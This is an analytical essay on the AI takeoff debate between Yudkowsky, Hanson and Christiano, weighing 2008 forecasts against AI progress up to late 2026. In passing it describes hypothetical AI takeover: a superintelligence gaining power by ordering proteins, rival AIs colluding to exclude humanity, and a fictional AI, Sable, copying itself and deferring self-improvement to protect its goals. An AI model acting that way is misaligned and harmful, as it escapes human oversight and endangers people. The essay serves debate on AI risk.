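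Yudkowsky thought AIs would find it hard to share what they had learned. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" he asked readers to picture two AIs that see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further thoughts on it, so even if they started with identical code, they are now in effect thinking in different languages. AIs with different designs would find it even harder to exchange what they had learned. He pointed out that in 2008 nobody could buy learned knowledge and add it to a new program. Programmers shared raw data at most, and each program did its own learning.

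Improvements to code would be just as hard to trade, because a change that helps one design may not work in another. An AI that could understand and adapt an improvement from another design would already be able to do AI theory, and Yudkowsky expected the takeoff to have started by then. He ruled out an economy of specialised AIs because he thought an AI able to do biology research at a human level would need so much general ability that it could learn many other jobs too.

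People would be worse placed than any AI, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a brain. Economists might answer that the less able party still gains from trade. Yudkowsky replied that trade takes time and effort, such as explaining a task and checking the result. An AI thinking thousands of times faster than a person would not spend what felt like a year explaining a problem to get a slow and probably wrong answer.

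### Leaks, small improvements and Engelbart

Hanson replied in "Shared AI Wins" on 6 December that new technologies usually begin with many incompatible designs, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then settle on a few standards. After that, groups that share improvements overtake loners who start from scratch. He therefore saw the incompatible AI projects of 2008 as typical of a young field and weak evidence of what a mature one would look like. He also thought that most of what makes a mind capable is accumulated content, and that there is too much of it for one project to gather alone.

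Hanson's best test case was Douglas Engelbart, a computer engineer who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team publicly demonstrated the mouse for the first time, along with working hypertext and video conferencing. If a small group with the right insight could pull ahead of everyone else by improving its own tools, this one should have. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools had not made it unusually productive, even at making tools. Hanson concluded that a tool needs a few key insights and also thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

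Yudkowsky replied in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive" that the loop had been far too weak. A word processor makes it easier to move text around, but the hard part of writing happens in brain circuits that no software of the time could reach. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the labour of writing came from using a typewriter, an expected gain of 20 percent would shrink to 2 percent. Engelbart also depended on the outside world for nearly all his progress. If a team makes only 1 percent of the progress it uses, a tool that makes the team 50 percent more productive speeds up its overall progress by only half a percent. To pull ahead, a project has to do most of the work that drives its progress itself.

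This explains Engelbart's failure well, but it is also a large concession. By the same reasoning, an AI company that depends on outside chips, data and published research will not pull far ahead until it can replace most of them, however clever its AI is.

Yudkowsky challenged Hanson's rule of testing concepts on familiar cases first. He asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only ideas tested before it existed. Hanson admitted that some imaginary observers might not have had enough evidence to foresee it. People who follow his rule can therefore fail to foresee the largest events. That is a real weakness, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky's ideas were the right ones to use instead. Yudkowsky also noted that Hanson's own model of growth with machine workers made their labour cheaper over time but left out minds that think faster than people.

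By 10 December Hanson felt that there was "just not much there". In "What Core Argument?" he wrote that an AI that starts much weaker than one person and ends up stronger than the whole world has to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, and he understood Yudkowsky to mean that this would take about a week. Yudkowsky said that was wrong, and that he expected some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then growth of two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, and more after that.

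A day later Yudkowsky added that a takeoff lasting two years would still "carry the weight of the argument". Hanson said that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that projects have kept secrets for two years before. By then he had loosened his claim about speed considerably, and the danger he described depended more on one project staying ahead and unnoticed.

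### The field in 2026

Sharing between AI systems has developed more as Hanson expected. Nearly all leading language models use some version of the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and a method that works in one model usually works in others. Developers also train models on text written by other models, a practice called distillation. Yudkowsky was right that nobody can simply move a skill from inside one network into another of a different design. He also noted that cheap computing makes it easier to share data and let each system do its own learning. He took this as a reason to expect gains to stay within the system that made them, but distillation shows that shared data can transfer much of one system's ability to another.

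The gaps between the leading AI models are small. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, beat the previous record on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks by five points, or about four months of progress at the recent rate. Eight days later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies and trail by some months.

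But an index can hide differences. When Epoch's staff graded the models by hand on tasks from their own work, Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable. These comparisons also leave out the stronger models that the leading companies have not released.

Yudkowsky did better on generality. One model now writes code, translates and answers medical questions, and no economy of narrow specialists has appeared. The record is mixed on how much an AI needs accumulated human knowledge. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, and today's models are built in a way fairly close to that. Yet he also said that an AI would have to inherit much of what humans had already worked out, and language models do so by training on a large part of what people have written. Yudkowsky expected a well-designed mind to need so little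 data that a small group of programmers could teach it at first. The leading projects instead need data centres that cost billions of dollars, which limits the race to a few companies but has not let one pull ahead of the rest.

None of this settles what happens once AI does most of the research, which is what Yudkowsky's claim was about. Today's small gaps arose while people did much of the work. In his arithmetic for Engelbart, a 50 percent improvement speeds up overall progress by only half a percent. If a company's own AI systems produce 80 percent of the progress it uses, the same improvement in those systems speeds up the whole by 40 percent. Distillation also requires access to the leader's model, so a company could prevent it by keeping its best model to itself, though it would give up the revenue, as Hanson's point about rent implies.

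Faster growth also makes a given lead worth more. If capability doubled every month, a four-month lead would be a sixteenfold advantage, and if it doubled every week, the advantage would be more than 100,000-fold. Monthly and weekly doubling are the two ends of the range Hanson had projected for the world economy. He could still reply that no single firm would grow that fast alone, because it would depend on suppliers and customers who were growing too. In a later post, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he expected a transition some time in the next few centuries, after which the economy might double every few months or faster. He expected the transition to last about a decade, which would give competitors plenty of time to copy.

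Many people now expect an intelligence explosion without relying on Yudkowsky's view that one system would pull ahead. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sums up their position as three claims: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world soon after. All three could be true even if several companies stayed level with each other. Whether one company pulls ahead depends on how quickly its AI makes new discoveries compared with how quickly they leak, and automated research could speed up both.

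## "AGI Ruin" and the evidence up to 2026

Yudkowsky kept the conclusion of his 2008 argument but came to rely less on an AI that rewrites its own algorithms. The shift was already visible in his response to AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind announced in October 2017. The program learned the board game Go purely by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level in three days. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), a comment on the blog of his institute, MIRI, Yudkowsky counted the program as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson.

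AlphaGo Zero learned without centuries of human Go theory and played better as a result, although Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge to matter more than the design of a mind. In about two years, Go programs had also gone from never having come close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human. Yudkowsky wrote that most of his 2008 case had been about self-improvement, but that Go showed "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". He admitted that he had not foreseen this and had lost money betting against it.

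AlphaGo Zero did contain a cycle, since the games it played became the training data for its next version. But DeepMind's researchers wrote the learning algorithm, which stayed the same throughout training, so the program was not doing AI research.

Hanson had answered a similar claim about earlier Go programs in 2016, arguing in *How different AGI software* that a single innovation sometimes makes a big difference to a product, but that most progress comes from many small ones. Christiano later suggested that Go programs had improved suddenly because a large laboratory took over a problem that individual programmers had been working on, which is much less likely in a field where companies already spend heavily. Go also suits self-play unusually well, because the rules never change and every game ends with a clear result, whereas an experiment in AI research can tie up expensive computers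 for weeks. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence that fast gains don't require self-rewriting when feedback is quick and easy to get, but much weaker evidence about the speed of AI research.

### The takeoff argument in "AGI Ruin"

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 points on why he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human abilities, to kill everyone. Most concern alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. The argument about speed is mainly in points 1, 2 and 15.

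In item 1, Yudkowsky points out that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, passed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of self-play. He concludes that neither human ability nor human learning speed sets a ceiling for AI. The theoretical limit on learning from evidence is very high, because one bit of unexpected evidence can eliminate up to half of the remaining probability. Twenty such bits could in principle narrow a million equally likely hypotheses down to one. This limit leaves a lot of room above the human level, but it doesn't determine how quickly a real system would use that room, because working out what the evidence rules out takes computation.

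In item 2 Yudkowsky argued that a capable enough AI needs only a modest channel to the outside world to gain overwhelming power. His example, as in 2008, is an AI that builds molecular machinery from proteins ordered over the internet. Critics used to object that even a superintelligence might be unable to predict how proteins fold. Yudkowsky remarked that he heard this less often after DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of most proteins well. AlphaFold 2 answers that objection, but predicting a protein's shape falls far short of designing working molecular machinery. The larger change is that in 2022 Yudkowsky simply assumed a capable enough AI, however its makers had produced it, whereas in 2008 the AI became capable enough by improving itself.

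In item 15, Yudkowsky argues that fast gains in capability are likely and may simultaneously break many of the conditions that safety depends on. His evidence is human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, and for a long time human behaviour roughly served that end. This connection survived the arrival of farming, about 40,000 years into what he called a 50,000-year takeoff. Modern technology, including contraception, broke it in a short period at the end.

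In 2008, Yudkowsky had used human evolution differently, arguing from the growth of brains that better designs were not getting harder to find. By his earlier account, brains had stayed roughly the same for the ten thousand years in which the burst in item 15 happened. The burst came from accumulated knowledge, the factor Hanson had stressed all along. So the main example of a sharp gain that Yudkowsky gave in 2022 is one he would not have counted as recursive self-improvement in 2008.

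The phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears in none of the 43 items. The idea comes up only in passing. Item 3, for example, includes an AI that builds something smarter than itself on hacked computers among the systems that people must get right on the first try. The rest of the argument would stand without these mentions. But with the mechanism dropped, a reader who doubts that the gains will be fast now has little more to consider than the examples of Go and human evolution.

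Yudkowsky's argument also depended less on his claim that the gains would be local. In item 4 he expected five more projects to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first, so the leader would have only a short time to stop them. In item 34 he added that even twenty rival superintelligences would probably cooperate with one another and exclude humanity.

Yudkowsky returns to speed, copying and self-improvement in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where he and his co-author Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, list all three among the advantages that machine minds would have over people. In the book's fictional scenario, an AI called Sable spreads copies of itself but puts off making itself smarter because it can't yet be sure that a smarter version would share its goals.

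### Christiano's case for continuous growth

Christiano expected AI to transform the world quickly, but without a sudden break. In his 2018 post "Takeoff Speeds", which *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes at length, he made this testable by predicting that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent now, so even this "slow" takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history.

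His reason was that an AI modestly good at improving itself will come before one that is very good at it. The earlier AI would already speed up research, and people would use it to build the next one. He also rejected the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could greatly improve their ability at both. AI companies constantly select for usefulness, so they should pick up such easy gains as they appear.

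When the two argued in 2021, Yudkowsky returned to the example of the Chicago reactor, where a tiny change in the multiplication factor made a huge difference. He granted that a mediocre self-improver would come before a strong one, but thought the gap might be only a month, or an hour. He also expected regulation to keep early AI from having much effect on the economy, so output might grow at its usual rate until the world ended.

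Christiano's own scenario was also fast. He said that once AI had doubled the speed of the whole field, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, the whole series would end twelve months after the first doubling. He also thought a hard takeoff very likely if people were unable or unwilling to use AI in AI research for a long time and then suddenly began. His prediction of continuous progress therefore depends on developers using each generation of AI as it arrives.

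In his account of the exchange, Scott Alexander found the reactor analogy confusing because nothing in AI corresponds to losing neutrons. Any AI that can keep finding improvements will eventually become far more capable, so what matters is how long each improvement takes. (Diminishing returns could have an effect like that of lost neutrons if each improvement made the next much harder to find.) Alexander also pointed out that interns can do much of a laboratory's work while still needing a professor for the hardest problems. He concluded that Yudkowsky had to assume a wide range of AI ability over which better AI gives no further help with research, and he saw no evidence for such a range.

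Yudkowsky and Christiano found only one forecast to bet on, which was whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky thought this somewhat more likely than Christiano did. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. Alexander had said in advance that this result should move people a little towards Yudkowsky's view. The shift should be small because the bet was about how soon AI would become good at mathematics, not whether it would improve itself.

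Christiano answered the 2022 list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepted that AI systems might disempower humanity in an abrupt "coup", and that the step from AI with a large impact to an unrecognisable world would probably take years and might take months. But he denied that an AI "smart enough to improve itself" is a crucial threshold. He argued that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly speed up work on alignment. People would then have better tools for making AI safe, but only if they applied enough of the extra research to safety.

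In another discussion that year, Christiano asked why an AI should be so much better at AI research than at everything else. Improving AI is one human job among many, and he guessed that AI would surpass people at 15 to 60 percent of tasks before it surpassed them at this one. He traced the opposite view partly to Yudkowsky's old idea that people program badly because they have no "codic cortex", a brain region that would handle code as the visual cortex handles images. An AI with the equivalent of one might leap ahead. The coding models of 2022 had instead learned to program much as people do, with the same tools.

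Soares replied that his view did not particularly rest on recursive self-improvement. He expected AI to cross some threshold like the one that separates humans from chimpanzees, and guessed that he or Yudkowsky had earlier confused this with the threshold for self-improvement. He also thought that self-improvement would be harder to start in a huge, opaque network than in a cleanly designed mind. This is a substantial concession, because the case for a sudden jump then rests mostly on the comparison with chimpanzees, and Christiano has a good objection to that comparison.

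Christiano still thought the risk of an AI takeover was high. He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026 and gave a series of lectures in Toronto that November. He opened the lectures by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. He put the risk for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slowed down.

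That forecast shows that Christiano now takes seriously a future in which his 2018 test fails. If a superintelligence appeared in 2027 and soon doubled world output within a year, there would be no time for a complete four-year doubling first. The forecast is still consistent with his earlier view, because he had always given a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He also told Patel that no single current approach to alignment had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He hoped that AI systems would find the solution during the intelligence explosion.

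### The 2008 forecasts against the record

In "Permitted Possibilities, and Locality", which is part of the debate volume by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky set out which futures his analysis allowed.

| Outcome | Verdict in 2008 | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A crude AI improves itself up to the level of a very smart human, comes to understand intelligence, and explodes | Allowed, and the main danger | Has not happened |
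| Programmers push an AI smoothly up to average human ability, without it being able to do AI theory | Allowed, but less likely | Close to what happened |
| Programmers with deep insight build an AI that can prove its changes to itself are safe | Allowed, and the only route he saw to a safe AI | Nobody is close |
| A self-improving AI climbs to the level of a very smart human and stops | Ruled out | Not yet tested |
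| Programmers push an AI well past human level, and it keeps improving smoothly | Ruled out | Perhaps under way in some fields |
| Many specialised AIs trade skills and grow rich together | Ruled out | Has not appeared |

Yudkowsky said that a smooth rise to average human ability would count against him to some degree, because he thought it less likely than the alternatives. Language models developed roughly this way. People designed each generation, trained it with more data and hardware, and found it somewhat better than the last.

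He had limited this case to an AI that already uses huge amounts of hardware or would gain little from more, since otherwise a hundredfold increase might set off the explosion. Today's models meet this condition because they already use huge amounts of hardware. They do gain from more, but companies have been adding it for years as fast as they could pay for it, so no large reserve was left for an AI to seize all at once.

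AI ability has since risen smoothly past the human average in some fields. AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This is closer to an outcome Yudkowsky ruled out, in which programmers push an AI far beyond human ability without causing an intelligence explosion. He could reply that he meant general intelligence, including insight into the AI's own workings, rather than mathematical skill. Whether that reply works depends on how good AI is at AI research.

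### Whether AI has reached the threshold

Christiano denies that there is a crucial threshold, but he thinks an intelligence explosion may be close. He told Patel that laboratories should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets, because China could otherwise steal a superintelligence in the middle of the explosion. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes him calling the last three to six months "extremely alarming" and adding that the field looked roughly as one might expect shortly before a disaster. This is one well-informed person's judgement, and it doesn't measure how much of the research AI can do without people.

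A defender of the 2008 argument can say that AI has not yet reached the threshold, because Yudkowsky expected the jump only when an AI could do AI theory. As long as a model carries out assigned tasks quickly but depends on people to choose good ideas, progress would stop without those people.

The reactor analogy allows for a large speed-up before the threshold. Suppose that each improvement by people leads, on average, to k further improvements by AI, and each of those to k more. If k is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − k) times what people achieve alone. Progress is twice as fast at k = 0.5 and ten times as fast at k = 0.9, but in both cases it would eventually stop if people stopped contributing. On this crude reading, a doubling of speed means that AI research is about halfway to the threshold.

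A critic can accept this arithmetic and use it to argue against Yudkowsky. If progress visibly speeds up as k approaches 1, researchers get a warning and can measure how close the threshold is. This resembles Christiano's picture much more than a jump from almost nothing. And if every AI before the explosion counts as below the threshold, no earlier observation can refute the theory. Christiano made a similar complaint in 2021, that Yudkowsky could not win a bet on his view until the world ended.

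The defender's best answer is that the warning period may be short. In Christiano's own sketch, everything after the first doubling of research speed happens within a year.
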